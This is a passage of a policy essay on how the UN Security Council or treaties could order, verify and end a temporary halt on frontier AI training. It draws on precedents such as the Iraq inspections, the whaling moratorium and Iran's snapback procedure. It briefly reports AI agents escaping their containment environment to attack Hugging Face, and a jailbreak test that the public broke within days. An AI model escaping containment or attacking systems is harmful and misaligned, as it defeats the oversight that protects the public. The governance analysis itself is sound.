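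But the Council did not order anyone to do anything about Ebola. It put its finding in the preamble. In the numbered paragraphs, it encourages, urges and calls on states to act, and it "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. Burci and Quirin, who were both lawyers at WHO, doubt that enforcement would have helped much, because it had no particular target. An AI halt would have clear targets in the companies and their data centres, which makes an order more useful but also gives the countries concerned more reason to resist it.

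COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent. The Council passed its first resolution on the disease on 1 July 2020, nearly four months after WHO first called it a pandemic. The United States and China had spent much of that time arguing over whether the text should mention WHO. The resolution described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase than the Council had used for Ebola, even though COVID-19 killed far more people. This time, two permanent members blamed each other. An AI disaster that began in an American or Chinese laboratory would probably divide the Council in the same way.

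An incident that killed thousands of people would almost certainly meet the legal test if the Council wanted it to. A near miss could also meet it, since a threat need not have caused harm. Even the Hugging Face break-in might qualify in law, although the United States seems very unlikely to vote for that finding.

### Rules for every state

Most Chapter VII resolutions concern a particular country or conflict. Within 17 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, the Council passed resolution 1373, which set general rules. It requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. The Council took many of these duties from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, making parts of the treaty binding on all states before it had come into force.

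If a treaty text on incident reporting, inspections and emergency stops already existed, the Security Council could impose its main provisions within weeks, without waiting for ratifications. This may be the best use for the treaty texts that Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House want governments to draft before a crisis.

Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear technology. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials that go into them. A committee reviews how countries carry this out, but has no inspectors. The Council gave the committee a two-year term and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2032, while the duties on states have no end date.

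An AI resolution modelled on resolution 1540 could require each state to license large training runs and to give an official the power to stop them. That would close gaps in national law that could delay a halt. However, resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If the Council copied this definition, its rules would apply to an unlicensed laboratory but arguably not to OpenAI training a model under an American licence. The leading developers could then continue as long as their governments allowed it, much as resolution 1540 did not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals.

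Some governments also object to the Council making general law. India argued in 2004 that the Council was taking on a legislative role the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then a Council member, expressed similar doubts but voted for the resolution. The ICTY's judges had acknowledged that the UN has no legislature, but they did not think this took away any power the Charter had given the Council. The political objection is more serious. Fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, would make rules for 193 countries, many of which would have to implement them without having had a say.

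A temporary order would be easier to defend. In the debate on resolution 1540, Switzerland said that the Council should legislate only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. A six-month halt after a disaster would meet that standard better than resolution 1373 or 1540 does.

### Disarming Iraq

The Council came closest to controlling a country's technology when it disarmed Iraq. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It also had to accept long-term monitoring. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee all of this except the nuclear work, which it assigned to the IAEA. Iraq accepted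 the terms three days after the vote.

IAEA inspectors began work in mid-May, about six weeks after the resolution. Their powers went far beyond those in an ordinary arms treaty. They could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff, take samples and fly over the country. They later installed cameras and sensors at factories whose equipment had both civilian and military uses, and from 1996 Iraq and its suppliers had to report trade in such equipment. An AI authority would need similar arrangements, because the chips that train frontier models also have many harmless uses.

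The Council relied on sanctions to make Iraq cooperate. The 1990 embargo banned Iraqi oil exports, and under resolution 687 that ban would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. In principle, this gave Iraq a strong financial reason to finish quickly.

#### What the inspectors achieved

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA uncovered and dismantled a secret nuclear programme that its routine inspections had missed before the war. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no significant stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Inspections and sanctions had worked much better than most Western governments believed.

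However, the inspectors could not prove this at the time. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret, without keeping adequate records. It had also hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, so its later denials had little credibility. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, but it was much less certain about nerve agents and the materials for growing bacteria.

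#### Why the end took so long

The permanent members also disagreed about what the sanctions were for. American officials said the sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein was in power, which gave him less reason to disarm. Russia, France and China increasingly wanted to recognise Iraq's progress. Resolution 687 did not specify how much doubt about Iraq's disarmament was acceptable, and a single veto could prevent the Council from certifying it.

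Trust in the inspectors also suffered because UNSCOM relied on staff on loan from governments, and the United States used UNSCOM's operations to collect intelligence for its own purposes. In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes, and no inspector from UNSCOM or its successor worked there for almost four years. In December 1999 the Council voted, with China, France and Russia abstaining, to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were UN employees.

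Iraq admitted UNMOVIC only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The new body carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, though it still had unanswered questions about past programmes. It left in March 2003, just before the invasion, and never resumed its inspections. The Council did not end UNMOVIC's mandate until 29 June 2007, 16 years after it first mandated inspections in Iraq. Russia abstained from the vote because nobody had formally confirmed that Iraq had disarmed.

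Model weights would be even harder to account for than missiles because they are easy to copy and hide. An AI mandate that ended only when inspectors had found every copy might never end. A better condition would be evidence that large chip clusters had stopped forbidden work, which inspectors can check at known sites. The Council should also decide in advance how much uncertainty it would accept, and hire inspectors who do not report to a rival government.

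### When the permanent members might agree

The Security Council imposed disarmament on Iraq in 1991, when Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. The United States and China, which host most frontier AI development, both have vetoes and would not let the Council impose similar controls on them. Russia, Britain and France could each block a resolution too, so Council approval is harder to get than an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Russia, which has no leading AI developer, might welcome a halt that let it catch up, or it might demand concessions on other issues in return for its vote.

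The Council would be most useful after the United States and China had already agreed to stop. It could then extend their terms to all other countries, much as it did with Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September, and the Council made it binding 13 days later. Russia had been protecting Syria in the Council, so the agreement between the two powers made the resolution possible. For AI, such a resolution would also ease a main worry for both the United States and China, that developers might move to a country outside the agreement.

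The permanent members might also consent if the danger came from outside their own countries. If a company without a powerful government behind it lost control of a model in a country with large data centres but no veto, the Council could order that country to declare its chips, admit inspectors and suspend training, and could ban chip sales to it until it complied. This would be similar to what the Council imposed on Iraq, and an embargo might work well because so few firms make advanced chips. But if the data centre belonged to an American company, the United States would probably insist on dealing with the problem itself.

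A permanent member might also allow a measure that it would not openly support. Three of the five abstained on the resolution that created UNMOVIC, which allowed it to pass. A government facing a frightened public could likewise abstain on a short halt, particularly if it had already stopped its own developers and wanted others to follow. It would be much less likely to accept open-ended inspections, because it would depend on the other permanent members to end them.

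### What remains possible after a veto

A veto would rule out a binding halt, but the Council could still discuss the incident and question witnesses. Under the Council's procedural rules, nine members could insist on a meeting, and they might be able to set up a small inquiry. In 1959 the Soviet Union voted against creating a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos. The Council created it anyway, because the president ruled that the decision was procedural and therefore not subject to a veto. This is a rare exception, and a permanent member would contest any attempt to repeat it.

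The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain offers slightly more hope. A country that accused the United States of hiding an AI accident could argue that the United States had no right to vote on an investigation under Article 34. But members have seldom observed this rule, and they can avoid it by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute. The rule also does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

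Nine Council members can also send a deadlocked question to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Council did this after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly met the next day, and within the week 141 countries had called on Russia to withdraw, but it did not. The Assembly's recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of those voting and are not binding. A recommendation to pause frontier training could still give political backing to a coalition that wanted to restrict chip sales or market access.

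The General Assembly can also create its own investigative body. In December 2016, after repeated Russian vetoes on Syria, it set one up to collect evidence of war crimes. The Syrian government would not cooperate, so investigators relied on witnesses, documents and digital records from elsewhere. An AI inquiry could similarly gather logs from affected companies and testimony from former employees. Without access to the developer's servers, though, it might be unable to establish what the model had done or whether it was still running.

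### How ready the Council is

The Council held 23 meetings specifically on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal, according to Security Council Report. In October 2024 all 15 members agreed that scientific developments deserved more systematic attention, but later attempts to get regular analysis from the secretary-general failed.

The United States has also changed its position. It hosted the Council's second formal debate on AI in December 2024, but the Stimson Center reports that by September 2025 the United States was rejecting centralised international control. It repeated that view at the Council's meeting a year later. Russia said the Council would only duplicate work done elsewhere. Four members, of which only France was permanent, issued a joint statement on AI at the end of 2025. The Stimson Center notes that they avoided taking a position on AI governance.

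NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) identifies five gaps in the Council's preparation:

1. It has no regular access to technical experts on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out when AI might create a threat to the peace under Article 39.
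5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The center is mainly concerned with AI in armed conflict and did not write this list with a halt to frontier development in mind. The first and fourth gaps matter most for such a halt. The Council would depend on the developer or its government to explain an accident, because it has no experts of its own. It could also spend the first days of an emergency debating whether it had the right to act, because it has no agreed approach to Article 39. The third gap is less of an obstacle to a general halt, since the Council treated the Ebola outbreak as a threat without blaming anyone.

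The center does not think the permanent members would currently agree to create a dedicated AI body. It recommends using existing arrangements, including regular briefings and a clearer understanding of Article 39. Security Council Report proposes an informal group of experts on technology and security. Interested members could probably start one without a formal vote, as some did for climate and security in 2020. The group could draft a resolution and keep a list of specialists the Council could consult within a day of an accident.

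## How a temporary mandate ends

A halt to frontier training would need a rule for ending it, whether the Security Council ordered the halt or states agreed on it among themselves. There are six main ways to end control, and a mandate can combine several of them:

| Way of ending | How it works | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Control ends on a set day | It ends anyway |
| Periodic renewal | Members vote at intervals on another term | The text's renewal default applies |
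| Relaxation condition | A restriction loosens when a stated condition comes true | The restriction stays until somebody certifies the condition |
| Staged loosening | Restrictions end one at a time, by date or by condition | Stages with dates go ahead and the others wait |
| Individual withdrawal | One state leaves, usually after a notice period | The others stay in, but may soon want to leave too |
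| Later specification | States accept restrictions now and write the ending conditions later | The first text has to provide an answer |

Some temporary mandates have a sunset clause that ends them automatically, while others continue until someone decides to end them. The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The UN mission in Kosovo has no end date and continues until the Security Council decides otherwise. An agreement may also include relaxation conditions, which set out when its controls can be loosened. A relaxation condition that ends the whole agreement is called a termination condition.

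### The renewal default

The renewal default is what happens if a term runs out and members cannot agree on the next one. In the Security Council, it can matter more than what most members want. Suppose the Council orders a halt that comes up for review on 30 June. The table shows how three versions of the text would work:

| Members' wishes on 30 June | Lapses unless renewed | Continues until revoked | Continues until any nine members vote to end it, with no veto |
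|---|---|---|---|
| 14 want to continue, one permanent member wants to stop | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| 14 want to stop, one permanent member wants to continue | Ends | Continues | Ends |

Under the first two versions, the views of the other 14 members make no difference. In 1993 David Caron, an American professor of international law, used the term "reverse veto" for the problem with the second version, in which a permanent member uses its veto to keep a measure going after others want to end it. A single government could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place this way. Caron thought the reverse veto damaged the Council's legitimacy, and suggested that the original resolution include a different voting rule for ending the measure.

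The third version does this, and it is the only one in which the majority decides. But under it the United States and China would each lose the power to end the halt alone and the power to keep the other from resuming. They would probably insist on the first version, because either of them could then get out of the halt at the next renewal, as could Russia, Britain or France.

A measure that needs renewal can also end without a veto. Renewal takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, so seven abstentions are enough to stop it. The immunity from prosecution that the Council gave some UN peacekeepers in 2002 ended in a similar way.

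The United States had not joined the new International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and feared political prosecutions of American peacekeepers. It blocked the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia until the Security Council dealt with the issue. The Washington Times (2002) reported that an earlier American proposal would have renewed peacekeepers' immunity from the court automatically every year, while a later one required a new vote each time. The Council unanimously adopted a one-year immunity in resolution 1422, according to UN News' *Security Council asks ICC not to bring cases against peacekeepers* (2002).

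The Council renewed the immunity in June 2003 through resolution 1487, with 12 votes in favour and France, Germany and Syria abstaining. It expressed its intention to renew the immunity every July for as long as necessary, but this did not oblige any member to vote for it again. According to a United Nations press release (2003), Secretary-General Kofi Annan hoped that renewal would not become "an annual routine". France's representative said that the two reasons for its support in 2002, the danger to the Bosnia mission and American concerns, were now in the past.

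In May 2004 the United States demanded an early vote on a third year. Human Rights Watch's *Ahead of U.N. Resolution on Iraq, U.S. Tries to Exclude Its Troops* (2004) points out that renewal was not due for another five weeks and that American forces had been abusing prisoners in Iraq. The United States then offered a compromise text that, according to the news site Scoop, reportedly acknowledged that this renewal would be the last. Washington gave up on 23 June because it lacked support. RFE/RL (2004) adds that it had by then secured protection through bilateral agreements with nearly 90 states, which made the loss easier to accept.

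The immunity lapsed at the end of the month. If the Council had accepted automatic renewal in 2002, the immunity might still be in force, because ending it would have required a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed.

But the same case shows the danger of frequent renewals. The United States obtained the immunity by threatening a mission in Bosnia that had little to do with it. If a halt on AI needed renewal every six months, any permanent member could demand an unrelated concession twice a year.

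An AI mandate should also keep its inspectors in place for at least as long as the halt, and preferably for a few months afterwards. The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed a month later, although the sanctions stayed in force. In Syria, Russian vetoes ended a joint investigation into chemical attacks in November 2017, weeks after the investigators had blamed the government for a sarin attack.

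### Ending clauses in existing treaties

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an agreement to limit AI should end, and begins with nine earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them lists criteria that would end it because it had achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before then:

| Agreement | Duration | How a state can leave | Use of the clause |
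|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
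| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | None |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | None |
| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
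| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year's notice, citing extraordinary events, but not during a war | None |

(For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Finke gives six months' notice, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

This finding is less surprising given that most of these agreements were meant to be permanent. Nobody expects biological weapons, for example, to become safe enough to allow. An interim authority might achieve its purpose, so its founders would have more reason to define success.

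Arms-control treaties usually let a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, which were not parties to the treaty. The clause makes states more willing to join, but it also lets a treaty's most important member leave within months, even if the treaty has unlimited duration.

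Notice periods can cause disputes too. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI mandate could avoid this dispute by requiring the full notice period to restart after any suspension.

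The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make leaving much harder. Scher and colleagues copy the usual withdrawal clause but require 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. It could still face "protective actions", including military strikes, if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. A government that wants to leave so it can train a frontier model is unlikely to give up its chips first. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and putting data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips. These measures would constrain a state more than a promise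 would, but few governments would agree to them for a short emergency.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to a limit on training compute, while a few states outside the agreement could eventually develop frontier AI. None of the members can physically stop another, so the main reason to comply is reputation. A good relaxation condition would then have four qualities:

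- Accuracy: it reflects the real level of risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent it from ever being met.
- Verifiability: it is clear when the condition has been met, and the evidence convinces every member.
- Preservation of sovereignty: members keep a plausible way out if their assessment of AI changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

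These qualities conflict. A date is easy to verify but says nothing about risk, whereas progress in safety research says more about risk but is hard to measure. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades for seven kinds of condition are as follows:

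| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
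| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Verifiability should probably rank higher after a catastrophe. Finke argues that members who fear AI more will care less about verifiability, because they will accept a condition that can be verified with less certainty if it is more accurate. But an incident could make the United States and China both more afraid of AI and more suspicious of each other. If they then disagreed about whether a condition had been met, one might resume training while the other still considered training a violation.

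An agreement without a relaxation condition would be subject to the general law of treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties together can end a treaty at any time. One state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. The convention also makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building better AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because the exception covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a halt would foresee an outsider catching up.

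The absence of new incidents would be a poor condition for ending the mandate. It would reveal little about whether new models were safe, since a halt would prevent anyone from training them. The condition would also be difficult to meet literally. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors, so the mandate would have to define which incidents counted. A state that wanted the halt to continue could also stage an incident.

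A global AI project could reduce the pressure on companies to race by having them work together. But it would be hard to set up, and any state whose participation the agreement required could prolong the halt by refusing to join. The project would still need a rule for deciding which models were safe to develop.

The most accurate condition for ending the mandate is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Members could appoint a council of experts to judge this progress. If the council estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, governments might reject an estimate based on priorities different from their own. More specific questions would be easier to settle. The council could ask for mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements, a full account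 of the concepts behind its outputs, or evidence that people cannot make it produce dangerous material.

The last of these is the easiest to test, but a good result can be misleading. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If passing the first test had been enough to end the halt, training would have resumed based on a result that soon proved too optimistic.

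### Who could certify that AI is safe

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions in their draft treaty, though they leave the details open. They do not name a separate certifier for each, so the candidates in this table are only possibilities:

| Condition | Possible certifier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A strong field of alignment research (making AI pursue what people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years | A scientific panel with American, Chinese and other members | Methods that work on present models might fail on much more capable ones |
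| Established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | A survey of specialists | Nobody can test the methods on superintelligence before it exists |
| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI | Inspectors and national AI safety institutes | Someone could still steal or copy a model after the inspection |
| A globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution | An auditor independent of the project | The states running the project might control the auditor |

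The third condition suits an interim authority best because inspectors could check much of it within months. The second might take decades. Scher and colleagues say world leaders could also require progress on unemployment, geopolitical instability or the concentration of power. These are serious problems, but each extra condition would give somebody another reason to prolong the halt.

The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, no matter who certified that the conditions had been met. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, but the other parties could not use it to lift the restrictions. If the United States thought the conditions had been met and China did not, the halt would continue unless the United States withdrew. The draft treaty therefore has the same reverse veto as a Security Council resolution that continues until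 revoked.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they think stopping too early is the greater danger. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They also doubt that AI systems could quickly automate the necessary safety research, since early systems might be incapable of it or untrustworthy. Their argument is reasonable if superintelligence could cause human extinction, but it does not justify a mandate with no end date after a more limited accident.

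### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends deferring the most difficult decisions:

1. The agreement starts with a limit on training compute and should end after five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes relaxation conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the organisation determines when they have been met, and the limit can rise in stages.
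4. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
5. Any state can leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The precedent for the first two steps is the protection of the ozone layer. States adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 without binding limits on emissions because they were not yet sure which measures to take. Two years later, they added the limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order, putting the restrictions first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Experience with the halt should also improve those conditions, for example by showing whether safety research still progresses under it.

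The parties would have to approve the conditions because a new organisation might make them too strict or too lax. This protects sovereignty but makes agreement harder. With China and NATO's 32 members, there would be 33 parties, and any one of them could block the conditions under unanimity. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide instead. The recommendation is unclear about what would happen if the parties disagreed about an extension, though the five-year end date implies that the agreement would lapse.

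The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how soon a non-signatory could start a training run at the legal limit, once it had enough chips and began building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free to train again by the time the non-signatory could start. Finke notes that monitoring might give earlier warning, while smaller data centres might take less time to build. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

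But the same clause would also let China or the United States leave, so a five-year agreement would protect each of them from the other for only four months at a time. A longer notice period for countries with frontier developers might help, but those countries most want a quick exit. Finke would leave out the clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no exit, since Japan ended it for everybody as soon as its terms allowed.

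A fixed limit on compute would also lose most of its effect over five years, since models trained below the limit would keep improving, as Finke acknowledges. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of that period could match one that would have required about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

The plan would probably work better for an interim authority on a shorter timetable. States could impose a six-month halt, require draft conditions within three months, and spend the other three negotiating. The conditions would be cruder than five years of research could produce, but they would only have to address the kind of accident that had just occurred.

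### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling shows that a measure with a review date can become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, voted to reduce commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the ban's effects on whale populations by 1990 and to consider setting other limits. The ban is still in force.

The Commission promised only to consider a change. Lifting the ban takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members voting can keep it in place. This is another reverse veto, but a group of states has to exercise it together.

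The Commission's scientists did most of what the members had asked. They developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a population, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. But members also wanted a system of inspection and could not agree on one. By then, many governments opposed commercial whaling altogether, regardless of how many whales there were. In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

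Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that it gave badly depleted whale populations time to recover, and that lifting it in 1990 might have been a mistake. Most of the countries that wanted to hunt avoided the ban without its being lifted. Norway had objected in time, so the ban never applied there, and Iceland left the Commission and later rejoined with a reservation. In 2018, members voted 41 to 27 against another Japanese proposal to resume whaling. Japan then left and restarted commercial hunts in its own waters the following year.

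An AI halt could develop in the same way. Some governments might support it because they feared another accident, and others because they wanted to protect jobs or stop superintelligence permanently. If new safeguards solved only the accident problem, the second group could keep the halt going. Withdrawal would also be much more dangerous than in whaling, since a country that left could build a system that endangered the rest. A mandate would therefore need to state a narrow purpose and lapse unless members renewed it. Governments that wanted a broader ban could try to negotiate one separately.

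### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists ended another moratorium much sooner. In the early 1970s, they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria. In July 1974, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the dangers or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading.

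About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. More dangerous ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the conference advised against a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

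The pause had a relaxation condition followed by staged loosening, and both worked. The scientists had to match each kind of experiment with protections that others could inspect, but they did not have to prove that the technology was safe in general. The pause covered only a limited set of experiments, so researchers could do other useful work in the meantime.

This was easier than it would be for AI because the field was small, commercial pressure was only beginning, and no government saw the experiments as decisive in a contest with a rival. The National Institutes of Health could also withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Critics complained that the conference set aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions, and that scientists with an interest in continuing had judged their own work. AI companies would face that last complaint if they wrote the conditions for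 ending a halt, and they would have far more money at stake.

A sealed laboratory can contain many kinds of bacteria, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an environment meant to contain them. Still, the Asilomar method would suit an interim authority. The authority could first allow small training runs under strong isolation, then larger ones if independent testers failed to break that isolation, while prohibiting the most dangerous methods.

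### The Iran deal and snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined an end date, a staged loosening of restrictions and a way to reimpose them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which was set to end on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions returned first.

Some restrictions ended earlier. Those on conventional arms sales expired in October 2020, and those on missile technology were to end in October 2023, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. This clause rewarded Iran for early proof but prevented disputes over that proof from delaying the end indefinitely. The IAEA had not reached that conclusion by October 2023, and the UN's missile restrictions expired anyway. An AI mandate with a similar clause might allow larger training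 runs on a set date even if no safety test had succeeded.

Under the deal's snapback procedure, a participant could notify the Council of a serious breach by Iran, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any Western permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because blocking the resolution would only help the sanctions return.

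The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still had the right to do so because resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and most countries ignored the attempt.

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had stayed in the deal. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, as the October deadline approached and two months after Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension a week later. The European governments and the United States held that the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China replied that the notice was invalid, partly because the Europeans had not kept their side of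 the deal. On 18 October, the three countries declared that resolution 2231 had expired as planned.

The two groups therefore disagreed about which rules were in force, and no court or official had the authority to settle the question for both. A country that sold arms to Iran could be acting lawfully in one group's view and breaking UN sanctions in the other's.

Snapback might make governments willing to loosen a halt sooner, because they would know that a rival could not block the halt's return. It would work well for limits on training runs, which data centres could start obeying again within a day. But a country could use a year of looser rules to train a much better model, and would still have it after the limits returned.

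To avoid repeating the disputes of 2020 and 2025, the drafters should also name the states that can trigger the restrictions and say whether a state keeps that right after leaving or breaking the agreement. They should choose one person or court to decide within days whether a notice is valid, and have every member agree in advance to accept the decision. Otherwise some companies might restart their training runs on the expiry date while their competitors are still under orders to stop.

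## How long a halt could hold

Members may stop honouring a five-year mandate long before it expires. During a halt, companies can keep buying chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. A country that cheated in the third year could therefore advance faster than one that cheated in the first, and its rivals would have less time to notice and respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, estimates when an agreement to pause frontier AI would collapse. In its model, two rival countries agree to a 36-month pause. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

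### The leader and the follower

One country, the leader, is six months ahead. The main danger in the model is that the other country, the follower, secretly resumes development while the leader stands still. The follower's progress each month then has two sources:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader, for example by copying its methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's example. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but that share falls as the gap closes and there is less to copy. Closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow.

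If own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the start is *G*, the time to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

This is why a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its original lead. In the example, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

In the full model, a country's own research speeds up because computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles once a year. The gap between the two countries stays the same while both comply with the halt, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap in less time. The response window is the time the secret project needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan initially assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

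Suppose inspectors need ten months to expose a secret project. That would be soon enough at the start of the halt, but a year later the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so the inspectors would be too late.

### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. He gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

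| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race, worth 1.0. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would detect an active secret project, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of catching the project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as:

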